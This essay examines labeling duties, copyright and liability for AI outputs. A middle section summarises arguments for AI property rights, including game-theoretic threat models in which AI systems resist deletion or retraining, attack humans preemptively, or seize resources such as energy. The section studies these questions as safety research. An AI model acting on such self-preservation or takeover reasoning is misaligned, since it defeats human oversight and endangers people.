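The European Union and China require marks on AI outputs whether or not anyone owns them. Under the EU's AI Act, companies that provide generative systems must mark outputs in a way software can detect, such as with a *watermark*, a hidden pattern in an image or text. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but a compromise that lawmakers reached in May gave systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. People who publish deepfakes must disclose them. People who publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest must also disclose it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. That exception gives publishers a reason to review AI text, which no one did for page six of the shredder manual, although the rule probably doesn't cover product manuals.

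China's labeling rules have been in force since 1 September 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content and hidden labels in the file's metadata. The hidden labels identify the service provider and give the item a reference number. Platforms must check for these labels, and no one may remove, alter or forge them. A user can ask for content without a visible label, but the provider must then keep records for at least six months.

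For someone investigating an injury, the Chinese reference number is the most useful of these measures. The steps on page six could be in the wrong order for at least three reasons. The employee may have typed the wrong specifications, the deployer's template may have put the steps in that order, or the developer's model may have made the mistake. With a reference number and the provider's records, an investigator could recover the request and the version of the model, and work out which of these happened. If the model made the mistake, manuals for other machines may contain it too, and the developer can only warn those firms and correct the model if it hears about the accident. If the firm says that its own engineer wrote the manual, the investigation is likely to end with the engineer.

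The American disclosure duty does much less for the injured customer, who will never see the registration form. Craig makes a similar distinction in discussing the computer scientist Timnit Gebru's comparison between training data and restaurant food. Craig points out that ingredient lists protect the person who eats the meal, not the suppliers of the flour. Registration is more like a record for suppliers, since it settles who owns which part.

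Labels can be lost or left out. A hidden label in a file disappears when someone prints or retypes the text, and watermarks in text become hard to detect after heavy editing. People planning a fraud can run a downloadable model on their own computers and leave the marks out. Leaving outputs unowned also makes copies harder to trace, because nobody needs a license to reuse them, so there are no contracts showing where a dangerous text has gone.

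Granting title to raw outputs would remove one reason for hiding their origin, but probably not the most important one for a firm like the shredder maker. The firm would gain about $50 from owning its manual, in the earlier example, and could lose far more if a jury learned that nobody had read the AI's instructions before printing them. Other people have reasons to hide their use of AI that are unrelated to copyright, because their clients pay for human work or their readers prefer it. Dornis's proposal to let owners keep their rights only if they admit that an AI system made the work would address the illustrator's case, but it would not sway a firm that is willing to give up the copyright.

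## The case for letting AI systems own what they make

Under the arguments so far, an output belongs to a person or company, or to no one, but not to the system that wrote it. The shredder firm's employee typed one sentence, and a language model chose every word of the manual. Anyone who takes the labor rationale literally has to explain why the model has no claim to it.

### Whether a machine can own its work

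For Locke, people own their labor because they own themselves, but a model belongs to its developer. Locke counted the grass his horse had bitten as his own, and by the same reasoning whatever a model writes belongs first to the model's owner. This describes how the law treats models without showing that the law is right. But it means that doing the work isn't enough to make a model the owner, so anyone who thinks a model should own what it writes needs a separate reason why it should own itself.

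Others object that a machine needs no incentive to produce work. *Generative AI Is a Crisis for Copyright Law*, in Issues in Science and Technology, makes much the same point as the D.C. Circuit did. The model wrote the manual without pay and would write another on request.

That may not hold for future systems that pursue goals of their own. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* predicts that such a system would work harder and invent more if it could spend its earnings on those goals, and would shirk if its owner took everything. The evidence comes from human history, where by one estimate Russia's industrial output rose by between 39% and 86% after serfdom ended. But a developer can train a model to produce good manuals without wages, while a landowner could not change what a serf wanted, so the comparison applies only where training has failed to give a system the goals its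 developer intended.

The remaining objection is that AI systems lack *legal personality*, the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Longreads' *To Whom Does the World Belong* (2024) points out that they cannot own property, save money or claim citizenship, and that nobody has a meaningful way to punish them. Lawmakers could change most of this. Corporations are not human either, but the law lets them own property and sue. Punishing an AI system would be harder, since a fine deters only someone who has money and a use for it.

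Ryan Abbott, who represented Thaler in court, and the lawyer Elizabeth Rothman avoid these objections in *Disrupting Creativity* (2023). They would name the AI system as the author and let a person hold the rights, as Thaler did on his form. The machine would not need a bank account, and nobody would have to claim that a person wrote the text, which removes one reason for hiding an AI system's role. The proposal leaves open which person should hold the rights. Gabison, who compares the machine with its creators, owners and operators, finds that giving any of them exclusive rights distorts the others' incentives, and would leave the works in the public domain.

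### Why both sides would strike first

The most developed case for AI ownership rests on human safety rather than on what a machine deserves. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that AI systems would be less dangerous to people if they could own property. They consider future systems that match people at most work, reason strategically and have goals that partly conflict with human ones. They set aside whether such systems are conscious because their argument depends only on how the systems behave. The argument is limited to systems of moderate power, which people cannot reliably control but which could lose a fight with people, because people can switch off weaker systems and far stronger ones would have nothing to fear from them.

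Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system spends resources on the wrong goals, the developer loses money and will want to delete or retrain it, and the police and courts would back the developer. The system cannot reach its goals if it is deleted or retrained, so it has a reason to resist. Each side also has a reason to disable the other permanently, because an opponent that survives can strike back.

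Salib and Goldstein represent this with invented payoffs. In each cell below, the AI system's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking in both cases, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*.

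Threats of punishment would not help, because the AI already expects people to delete it. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a bare right not to be deleted would be enough. People could still make the system work for them around the clock, and the payoffs might look like this:

| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

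Here an exploited AI does better by obeying, and humans do better by exploiting it than by leaving it alone. This peace works because people give up 1,500 of the 5,000 that an unopposed attack would have brought them, but it is fragile. If the attack had been worth only 3,999, they would have to give up more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient, leaving them with less than 2,999, when they could get 3,000 by leaving it alone. People also give up something every day they honor the right, so the AI has reason to doubt that they will.

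### How trade changes the best choice

Ordinary commerce poses the same problem on a small scale, since a buyer who already has the goods gains by not paying. Contract law solves it by making whoever breaks the deal pay damages. In Salib and Goldstein's example, with the buyer's payoff first and the seller's second, the change looks like this:

| | Without a contract | With an enforceable contract |
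|---|---|---|
| Neither performs | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Only the seller performs | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Only the buyer performs | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| Both perform | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |

With a contract, a party always does better by keeping its promise than by breaking it. Keeping it yields 3 instead of 2 if the other side keeps its promise too, and 2 instead of 1 if the other side doesn't.

A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would not work, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But they could make smaller contracts, in which, for example, an AI system designs a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. The AI system would need the right to make contracts, the right to hold property, so that its owner could not seize the computing time, and the right to sue anyone who robbed or damaged it.

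These rights need not include ownership of outputs. An AI system could sell the shredder firm a manual, keep the fee, and give up any claim to the text, as a freelance writer might. Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on the system owning its earnings.

A single trade earns 3 and an unopposed attack earns 5,000, but an attack ends the game and trade can continue. After 1,667 rounds, trade has earned 5,001. The choice then becomes:

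| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI trades** | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

The AI now does best by trading if humans trade, but it still does best by attacking if humans attack. Peace has become possible but not certain, because each side does best by doing what the other does, a situation known as a *stag hunt*. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge this, but they think granting rights would help by showing AI systems which choice people have made.

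The result depends on how much less later gains are worth than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and say that including it would generally just require more rounds. But if each round is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before, even an endless series of trades adds up to a finite sum, which exceeds 5,000 only if the discount is below 0.06% per round. Peace would survive a discount of up to about 20% a year with one trade a day, but less than 1% a year with one trade a month. The discount includes any chance that trade will stop. These limits are only illustrative because the payoffs are, but they show that many small trades may not be enough to keep the peace.

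Salib and Goldstein also count an attacker's total as 5,000 whenever it attacks, as if attacking erased its past earnings from trade. An AI system that could keep those earnings would compare the gains from attacking only with the gains from future trade. Even after ten peaceful years, it would have a strong reason to attack if it expected trade to end soon. To deter an attack, the AI system must therefore expect a long future of trade at every point, not just at the start.

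Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases expected to surpass the other at every kind of work.

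### Peace when people have nothing to sell

Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, thinks peace between humans and AI systems could last even if the AI systems wanted nothing from people. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi pictures humans living on income from land, shares and other capital while AI systems do all the work. The AI systems would leave that capital alone because they would rely on the same property rules to protect them from one another.

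Assadi's main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution and take it all. He thinks they refrain mainly because other owners would then fear being next, and people would stop working and investing. He also points to Soviet Russia, where the state seized factories and crops between 1918 and 1921 and the economy collapsed.

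Filan (2026), in the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, objected that AI systems could adopt a narrower rule, under which those who do useful work keep their property and idle humans lose theirs. Assadi answered with three imagined kinds of AI system, from the weak A to the strong C. Better systems will eventually make A obsolete, and it will then live on its savings, as people do. A therefore has a reason to oppose a rule that takes property from those who do no useful work. Assadi also asked why, if engineers could keep upgrading A so that it never became obsolete, they could not upgrade people too. Filan thought this would be harder, because engineers can inspect and alter an AI system in ways they cannot with a brain.

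A greater difficulty is that AI systems might respect one another's property but not that of humans. American settlers took most of the land of Native peoples while their own titles stayed secure. Assadi argues that forcing out the Cherokee was a mistake because it made other tribes less willing to trust American offers. But the damage was to later negotiations, not to the settlers' property, so the case supports the worry more than his reply. He also concedes that the British colonists' destruction of Tasmanian society may have been rational, in the narrow sense that it served the colonists' interests.

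Assadi concludes that the danger is greatest if a powerful society of AI systems appears suddenly, and smallest if many kinds develop gradually inside the human economy. He puts the chance of a sudden leap, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own software, at 5–10%. A single system that dominated after such a leap would have no peers to alarm and no need for property rules. His argument also fails if AI systems can coordinate with each other well enough to do without such rules. He doubts they can, because even rational parties hide what they can do and struggle to commit to future behavior.

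### Promises, wages and wealth

Both arguments require AI systems to believe that people will respect their property, but a government could let them grow rich and then tax the money away. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies, like AI systems, cannot vote, yet few governments tax them to ruin, because that would end the trade. They would also grant rights early, while people could still command the systems, because giving up the profit from commanding them is a costly way to show good faith. Assadi would wait until systems have goals that persist from one task to the next. He thought Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model when he spoke, did not have such goals.

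Salib and Goldstein weaken their own case when they consider whether rights granted early would be hard to withdraw. They reassure readers that people would unite to override those rights if AI systems did something frightening enough. An AI system could draw the same conclusion and so expect to lose its rights in a crisis, when it would most need to rely on them.

Their argument also requires people to have something to sell. They expect AI systems eventually to do every task better than people, but they argue that trade could survive through *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she pays an accountant $300 because that half hour is worth $500. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its chips for work it values more. But this depends on which resource is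 scarce, because people need energy to live but not AI chips. An AI system short of energy would do better to take the world's supply and "let humans starve in the dark", as Salib and Goldstein put it.

In an earlier interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Filan added that wages might fall below what people need to live on, and that explaining a job to a person might take an AI system more effort than doing it. Salib agreed that both could happen. He thought it was very important that the end of trade not be obvious in advance, and Filan pointed out that this seemed to be a reason not to research the question.

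Wealth might also make an AI system strong enough that it no longer needs peace with people. Salib and Goldstein answer that rights increase the danger only if a system of moderate power can use its earnings to become so strong that it neither fears people nor gains from trading with them. To prevent this, they would bar AI systems from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. The penalty would depend on how much a breach helped the system gain power, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

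They argue that, at worst, rights would delay a fight that would otherwise come at once, although the delay could make it deadlier. That reply relies on the first table, where conflict is certain without rights. If developers could keep such systems under control, or train them well enough that their goals rarely clashed with people's, there would be no fight to delay, and the money would only add to the risk.

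People's share of wealth and decisions could also shrink without violence, which *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* calls "peaceful human disempowerment." Windfall Trust proposes taxing large AI fortunes in response, but heavy taxes would weaken the promise that AI systems can keep what they earn. It also argues that faster growth would eventually make up for the share that AI systems consumed. If they consumed half of everything, the economy would have to be twice as large as it would have been without those rights for people to break even. If rights raised growth from 3% to 4% a year, that would take about 72 years.

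### Who would build such systems, and who would pay for harm

Filan suggested to Salib that the proposal might work like a ban on advanced AI, because developers could not profit from systems that work for themselves. Salib agreed that granting rights alone might lead companies to move abroad or to build systems without goals of their own, which might be safer. He suggested instead that an AI system might owe its developer 15% or 20% of its revenue until investors had earned a hundred times what they put in. If training cost $1 billion and the share was 20%, the system would have to earn $500 billion before the payments ended. A cap that high should still attract investors, but few systems would ever reach it.

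Assadi thinks rights would give companies a commercial reason to make their systems safe. A company would have to train a system that wanted to repay it, and "only aligned AIs would choose to give their money to their creators". Salib and Goldstein instead take the system's goals as given. But repayment is a narrow test of good goals, because a system could pay its developer in full and still deceive customers or ignore a danger to strangers. And if a company trained a system to hand over everything it earned, the right to keep those earnings would change little.

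An AI system with its own money could also compensate the people it harmed. Salib told Filan that much of the liability should fall on the system, because its developer could no longer direct what it did. But he thought a developer that had trained it carelessly should probably be liable too, which would give developers a reason to take more care before release.

Victims would still need someone able to pay. Suppose the document-writing system were a legal person with $2,000 in the bank. The customer who lost two fingers could collect that much from it and would have to seek the rest from the shredder firm, the deployer or the developer. If the law let the system's liability replace theirs, a company could shield itself by leaving risky work to an AI system that was *judgment-proof*, meaning it had too little money to pay the full damages.

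Filan proposed that each AI system buy liability insurance from its developer. This would give the developer a reason to make the system safe. Salib objected that a single seller could charge an enormous price, since the system's freedom would depend on having the insurance. If other insurers could sell it too, the developer would have less reason to make the system safe.

Salib also noted that the law need not let an AI system declare bankruptcy, so a court could collect damages from its earnings for years. This would help victims of a system with good earning prospects. But by Salib and Goldstein's own reasoning, further penalties would not deter a system that already owed everything it would ever earn, because it would have nothing left to lose.

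## Whether owning outputs changes what AI companies invest

Windfall Trust expects AI systems to work harder if they can spend what they earn. People who want copyright for AI outputs similarly assume that companies invest more when they can own the results, and there is some evidence for this claim about companies. Thaler made this argument for AI developers in court, and Elmahjub rejects it. They disagree on the empirical question of how much less people invest when they cannot own the result.

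### Prices after the Thaler ruling

The most direct evidence comes from freelancers. Prices for AI-generated art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a federal trial judge in Washington ruled against Thaler in August 2023. This is the main result of *AI Art in the Gig Economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025), as cited by Yang and Zhang.

If the ruling caused all of that fall, about a third of the price was for exclusive rights and the rest was for having a suitable picture at all. For example, a client who would have paid $100 for an AI-made book cover with exclusive rights would pay only $68 for one that anyone may copy.

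The ruling was too narrow to be an obvious cause of such a large change. Thaler had named his machine as the author, while most freelancers choose, edit and combine what their tools produce. *Exactly the Wrong AI Copyrightability Case* (Mitchell, 2023) predicted headlines announcing that nobody can copyright AI art and warned that they would be wrong, because the judge had only confirmed that copyright requires a human author. *What the latest US court ruling means for AI-generated art's copyright status* (Yavuz, 2023) explained that other generative art might still qualify. As Quinn Emanuel point out, the U.S. Copyright Office had taken much the same position in March 2023, so a well-informed client learned almost nothing new in August. Either many clients relied on the headlines to understand the law, or something else was pushing prices down.

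AI makes pictures cheaper to produce, whoever owns them. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (2023) examined China's leading art outsourcing platform after an image generator from the company NovelAI leaked onto the internet. Average prices fell by 64% and orders more than doubled, with no change in the law. Freelancers in Bangladesh describe the same pressure in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). One group had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people now charge one, two or three. The designer who described this blamed inexperienced newcomers first, then AI and template sites such as Canva. Another freelancer's client got a lower price by saying that he could do the job himself with AI.

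Clients may also pay less for AI work because they think less of it. *The Dual Impact of AI Use Disclosure* (Hwang and Yang, 2025) found that creators who disclose using AI charge less than similar creators who do not.

Sellers who hide their use of AI could also distort the average price, because clients on a freelance platform, like the Copyright Office, mostly depend on people to admit that they used AI. Suppose four sellers of AI art charge $200 and six charge $80, an average of $128. After the ruling, three of the expensive sellers start describing their work as handmade. The average for the remaining seven is $97, a fall of 24%, although no seller has cut prices. Comparing AI art with handmade art over the same months would account for a general fall in prices but not for this effect, because the sellers who relabel their work move into the comparison group.

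The 32% is therefore good reason to think that clients care about exclusive rights, and a weaker guide to how much they care.

Chinese courts have created the opposite test by protecting some AI images. In 2025, the Changshu People's Court protected one and ordered the defendants to pay 10,000 yuan for losses and expenses, twenty times the award in the earlier case *Li v Liu*. Yang and Zhang mention an interview in which the presiding judge in one of the Chinese cases argued that protection would encourage people to use AI and so bring in investment. If that is right, prices for AI art in China should have risen after the first ruling, relative to prices elsewhere. Yang and Zhang cite no measurement of this. A clean measurement would be hard to get because protection in China depends on proof of control in each case, so buyers cannot know in advance whether a particular picture will qualify.

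Even if the 32% fall is real, developers would lose much less than 32% of their revenue. Suppose a freelancer pays $30 a month for an image generator and sells $600 worth of AI art. After the ruling she sells $408 worth, which is still far more than the subscription costs. Leaving aside the value of their time, only freelancers who had been earning between $30 and about $44 a month would cancel. Others might decide that the work was no longer worth their time, or go back to drawing by hand, but most of the loss would fall on the freelancers.

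### What older changes in copyright did

Economists have firmer evidence about older works, because wars and conquests sometimes changed copyright law for reasons unrelated to the works themselves.

Napoleon's conquests brought French copyright law to Lombardy and Venetia in 1801. Other Italian states came under French rule a few years later and got a new civil code that left out copyright, so composers there had no protection until the 1820s or later. *Copyright and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser 2020) compares the two groups using records of 2,598 operas from 1770 to 1900. The number of new operas a year rose by 2.2 more in Lombardy and Venetia than in the other states, a 157% increase over the pre-1801 average of 1.4. Without Milan and Venice, the increase was 66%. The new operas were also more popular and stayed on stage longer.

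Before the law, a theater paid a composer once, on delivery, and other theaters could get the score by bribing a copyist. The law let composers charge for every later performance. Money evidently mattered even to famous composers. When Rossini thought theaters in Naples paid too little, he announced pieces with "nothing new in them but the variations".

Longer copyright did not increase the number of new operas. Lombardy and Venetia each produced about 5.6 a year when protection lasted until ten years after the composer's death, the same number after it was extended to thirty years, and 5.1 after it was extended to forty. Few operas stayed in performance long enough to benefit. Of 173 notable ones, only 27 were still performed after 39 years, about when the shortest of these terms would have ended for a typical composer. Demand also mattered, since output rose by 182% in cities with two or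 more theaters and by 122% in cities with one.

An AI developer is in nearly the opposite position from a composer without copyright. The composer got one fee however often theaters staged the opera, while the developer collects a fee every time someone uses the model. The composer also spent four to eight weeks on each work, but a model generates a raw output in seconds. The Italian evidence fits a company that spends months on a work and then sells it, such as the Wuhan producer of the 47-episode drama. A first grant of copyright could matter a great deal to such a company.

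Ownership can also make existing work harder to build on. In 1942 the U.S. government began licensing American publishers to reprint German-owned science books without the owners' consent. In *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (2018), Biasi and Moser compared 334 of these books with Swiss books, which the program did not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Prices of the German books fell by 25% on average, and one multivolume handbook went from $128 to $84.50. Citations from English-language authors rose by 67%, relative to the Swiss books and to citations in other languages. The absolute increase was small, about 0.2 citations per book per year, according to the American Economic Association's *Increasing access to knowledge* (2021). The gain was larger in mathematics than in chemistry, where researchers need laboratories as well as books.

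Biasi and Moser measured only the benefit of access. The German authors had already written their books, so the results don't show how many later books publishers would have dropped if they had expected to lose their rights. The benefit would probably be smaller for AI outputs, because a chemist in 1942 had no substitute for the German handbook, while anyone who wants another shredder manual can ask an AI for one.

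*Does Copyright Affect Reuse?* (Nagaraj, 2017) offers more recent evidence. In December 2008, Google Books made every issue of the magazine *Baseball Digest* from 1940 to 2008 free to read online. Issues from before 1964 had lapsed into the public domain, and Nagaraj compared how Wikipedia editors used those issues and the ones still under copyright. Citations to the public domain issues grew 135% more than citations to the copyrighted ones, and copyright reduced traffic to the affected pages by 20%. The harm came from images rather than text, presumably because editors can paraphrase text but not a photograph.

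AI widens that difference, because a copier can have a system reword a manual in seconds. Ownership therefore does very little to prevent copying of AI text. It does more for AI images, which may be why the one measured fall in prices is for art.

### What developers sell

The largest AI and cloud companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in 2026, much of it on data centers and chips. Their spending has grown every year since the 2023 ruling, even though raw outputs have stayed mostly unprotected in the United States. Companies therefore do not need to own outputs to invest on this scale. The remaining question is how much more they might have invested if they did own them.

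OpenAI and Anthropic sell subscriptions and charge businesses by how much text their models read and write. Google does both and also rents out computing power, as Amazon and Microsoft do. All of them sell access, and because their customers want answers to their own questions, a copy of somebody else's answer is a poor substitute. When the rival copied the shredder manual, the developer lost at most the price of one more request.

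Suppose a tenth of a developer's revenue comes from customers who sell raw outputs, and these customers would pay a third more for a tool whose outputs they could own. By this rough calculation, ownership would raise the developer's revenue by about 3%. Customers who use outputs internally, such as companies that run AI-written code on their own servers, would pay nothing extra because they can already keep the code secret.

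More revenue does not necessarily lead to more investment. In London Business School's *To copyright or not to copyright*, Yang expects copyright in outputs to raise demand for AI products and encourage innovation if developers compete. He warns that with few competitors, it may mainly benefit dominant firms at consumers' expense.

The opinion piece *The Supreme Court Just Unleashed the Era of Radioactive Artist IP* (ArtsJournal, 2026) reverses Thaler's argument. It argues that denying copyright shifts value from the user to the company, because an illustrator who pays for Midjourney or Adobe's tools cannot own or license the output, while the platform keeps her subscription money. The piece is right that the user is the likely loser, but it overstates the law, which still protects whatever the illustrator adds herself. It also argues that a right to stop copying loses value as new pictures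 become cheap to make. If so, the discount that Li, Cheah and Kim measured should shrink as clients find it easier to order a new picture than to copy an old one.

### What contracts do and what title does

Developers' terms of service are another clue to what they value. Under OpenAI's terms of use in force in 2025, the user owned the output, and OpenAI assigned to the user all its "right, title, and interest, if any". Anthropic's commercial terms contained a similar assignment. Google assigned nothing but promised that it "won't claim ownership" of what its services generate. The words "if any" matter because a company cannot transfer a copyright that never existed. An American user who receives a raw output under these terms gets no right to stop others from copying it.

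All three companies kept control of one use of outputs, the development of competing models. OpenAI barred customers from using outputs to develop such models, Anthropic barred customers from using outputs to train them, and Google had a similar rule for people who build products on its Gemini models. If the shredder firm had got its manual directly from one of these companies, it could have printed and sold as many copies as it liked, but could not have used a collection of such texts to train a rival chatbot.

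People usually keep what they value, so giving outputs away while reserving this use suggests that developers care about their models rather than particular texts. The inference is weaker in the United States, where developers lose nothing by giving away a right the law does not recognize. It is stronger in Britain, where the developer might otherwise own a work as the person who made the "arrangements" for it.

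The reserved use, *distillation*, threatens a developer's main investment. A company trains its own model on another model's answers and so acquires some of its abilities at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with ChatGPT. Owning the outputs would give a developer little protection. Copyright covers the wording of each answer, but the new model learns from many answers and may never repeat one. A court might also excuse the training as fair use. A contract can forbid distillation even if the answers are in the public domain, and the developer can close the account as soon as it notices.

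But a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who collects AI outputs that other people have posted online has usually promised the developer nothing, and neither has the rival that took the shredder manual out of a box. Suing a foreign company that opened accounts under false names may achieve little. American courts also do not always enforce contract terms that restrict copying that copyright law would allow. Yang suggests that developers might do better to license distillation for a fee.

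Unlike a contract, copyright binds people who never agreed to it. A stock image site can make each customer promise not to resell a picture, but without copyright it cannot stop someone who saves the picture from the customer's website. An owner can also sell the copyright to a publisher, which would not pay much for promises made by earlier customers. However, people already sell AI images without secure copyright. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, reports that the arrival of these images raised sales on a popular image platform and displaced human creators.

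### Whose investment depends on title

For developers that sell access, then, ownership of outputs probably changes revenue by a few percent at most. The same is true of deployers that rely on subscriptions, such as the maker of the document-writing product.

A company that uses AI to produce films, games or picture libraries has the same reason to want copyright that Italian composers had, but it already owns the copyright in the parts its staff write, draw or edit.

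Users respond most to ownership when they sell or license what they generate. The freelancers in the price study are in this group, and the 32% fall reduced their income, whatever share of it the ruling caused. If they owned their pictures, they might spend more time choosing and polishing each one, or take on larger projects.

Most of the money that ownership of outputs attracts would therefore go into finishing and selling particular works. Very little would reach the companies that train the models, and they could spend it like any other revenue, on safety testing or on another data center.

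## Whether the owner of an output answers for the harm it does

Owning outputs probably brings developers little extra money to spend on safety. But ownership could also affect safety if the law made an output's owner pay for the harm it did. This seems fair, since otherwise the shredder firm could enforce its ownership of the manual against a rival but deny responsibility when the manual gets a customer hurt.

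### Dangerous dogs and careless employees

Two old rules make people pay for harm they did not personally cause. Anyone who keeps a dog they know is unusually dangerous pays for the injuries it causes, however carefully they kept it. An employer pays for the harm its employees do in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The usual reasons are that the keeper and the employer stand to gain from the arrangement and can control it, for example by building a higher fence or training the staff. Both reasons seem to apply to a firm that chooses to use AI and wants to own what the AI writes.

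But neither rule depends on owning the result. The dog corresponds to the AI system, not to the manual, and the law holds the dog's keeper liable. The rule about employers comes closer, because an American employer both holds the copyright in what its employees write at work and pays for their negligence. But the copyright and the liability each come from the employment, not from each other. An employer that sells the copyright is still liable to the injured customer. A company that buys the copyright in a freelancer's manual does not usually pay for a road accident that the freelancer causes while delivering it. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) argue in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* that neither rule fits AI exactly, since an AI system reasons in ways that a dog doesn't and the law does not count software as an employee.

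For most injuries, courts look for whoever acted carelessly, controlled the source of the harm, or sold the thing that caused it, and copyright seldom matters. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate poisonous ones, and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher owed them nothing, because the ideas in a book are not a product and a publisher has no duty to check them. But when instructions come with a machine, American courts treat inadequate instructions as a defect in the machine. A publisher could therefore own the copyright in a dangerous repair handbook and owe injured readers nothing, while a shredder manufacturer could owe damages for injuries caused by an inadequate manual whose copyright it doesn't own.

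### Outputs that copy someone else's work

An output can also do harm by copying work that someone else owns. If the shredder manual reproduced four pages of a competitor's manual from the model's training data, the competitor's claim would depend on who made the copy, not on whether the shredder firm owned the rest of the manual.

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024), the legal scholar Michael Goodyear imagines a student, Shane, who asks the chatbot Claude for a love song. The lyrics turn out to resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", and Shane posts a recording that 100,000 people watch. American courts decide such cases by asking who had *volition*, meaning who caused the copying. For example, when viewers recorded television programs on a company's remote machines, the courts held that the viewer who chose the program made the copy.

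Goodyear thinks that in most AI cases no person has volition. Shane, for example, did not ask for a particular love song, and the developer had tried to prevent copying. Goodyear would use a legal fiction and treat the AI system as the infringer. Under a test he calls "notice-and-revision", a developer would be liable if it learned of a specific problem and did not act to prevent it from recurring. A developer or user who encouraged the copying would also be liable. He fears that automatic liability would keep new companies out and entrench OpenAI and Meta.

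Part of his argument reverses the benefit-and-burden idea. The U.S. Copyright Office says that developers and users have too little control over an output's expression to own it, so he infers that they have too little control to infringe. This doesn't follow, because someone who photocopies a novel adds no expression and owns no copyright in the result, but still infringes. The proposal would also leave Swift unable to collect from anyone for the first copy, unless someone had encouraged it.

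Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright Infringements in Output of Generative AI* proposes dividing liability under EU law by cause. A user who deliberately steers the system toward a protected work is liable for the copy. The provider is liable if a short, open request produces a copy because of a flaw in training. A provider can also be liable for a copy it didn't make itself if it knew or should have known about the problem and took no reasonable technical measures against it. One such measure is removing works that appear many times in the training data, because the model is more likely to repeat them.

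European judges have so far held the AI companies liable. In November 2025, a Munich court found OpenAI directly responsible for nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced, although OpenAI's terms assigned outputs to users. The case was brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the judges made the provider responsible for preventing further copying, while accepting that it cannot easily remove training data from a finished model. The law firm MME (2026) reports that the court rejected a claim that distorted lyrics had violated the songwriters' personality rights, and that OpenAI appealed in early December 2025. The appeal was still pending in August 2026 (Simmons & Simmons, *GEMA v Suno AI*, 2026).

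The same court decided a similar case against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026. According to the law firm CMS, Suno had argued that the songs came mainly from GEMA's prompts. The court largely ruled for GEMA, and its order in *Final Judgment of 31 July 2026* (Munich Regional Court I, 2026) extends to altered versions of five songs and the refrain of a sixth. The ruling can still be appealed, despite the word "Final" in its English title. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding the provider liable rather than the user.

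The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of this question in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. One of the court's advisers, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that the opinion suggests Google could be liable when Gemini gives infringing answers. The judges don't have to follow it.

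In November 2025, England's High Court found limited trademark infringement in images from the generator Stable Diffusion that carried the watermark of the picture agency Getty Images. Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI* explains that the judge held the developer, Stability AI, responsible instead of the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. Getty had withdrawn its main copyright claim, so the ruling does not settle who answers for an output that copies a photograph. The judge let Getty appeal on a separate copyright point but refused Stability permission to appeal on trademarks, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reports that Getty was due to argue its appeal in 2026.

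The claimants in Munich and London sued companies, not users, so the rulings offer little guidance on whether a user is liable who sets out to copy a song or unknowingly publishes a copy. But they do show that a company can be liable for an output it does not claim to own.

### Outputs that injure people

EU member states must apply a new Product Liability Directive to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products. As Mukherjee and Chang note, it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers. Individuals, but not companies, can claim for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some losses of property and data.

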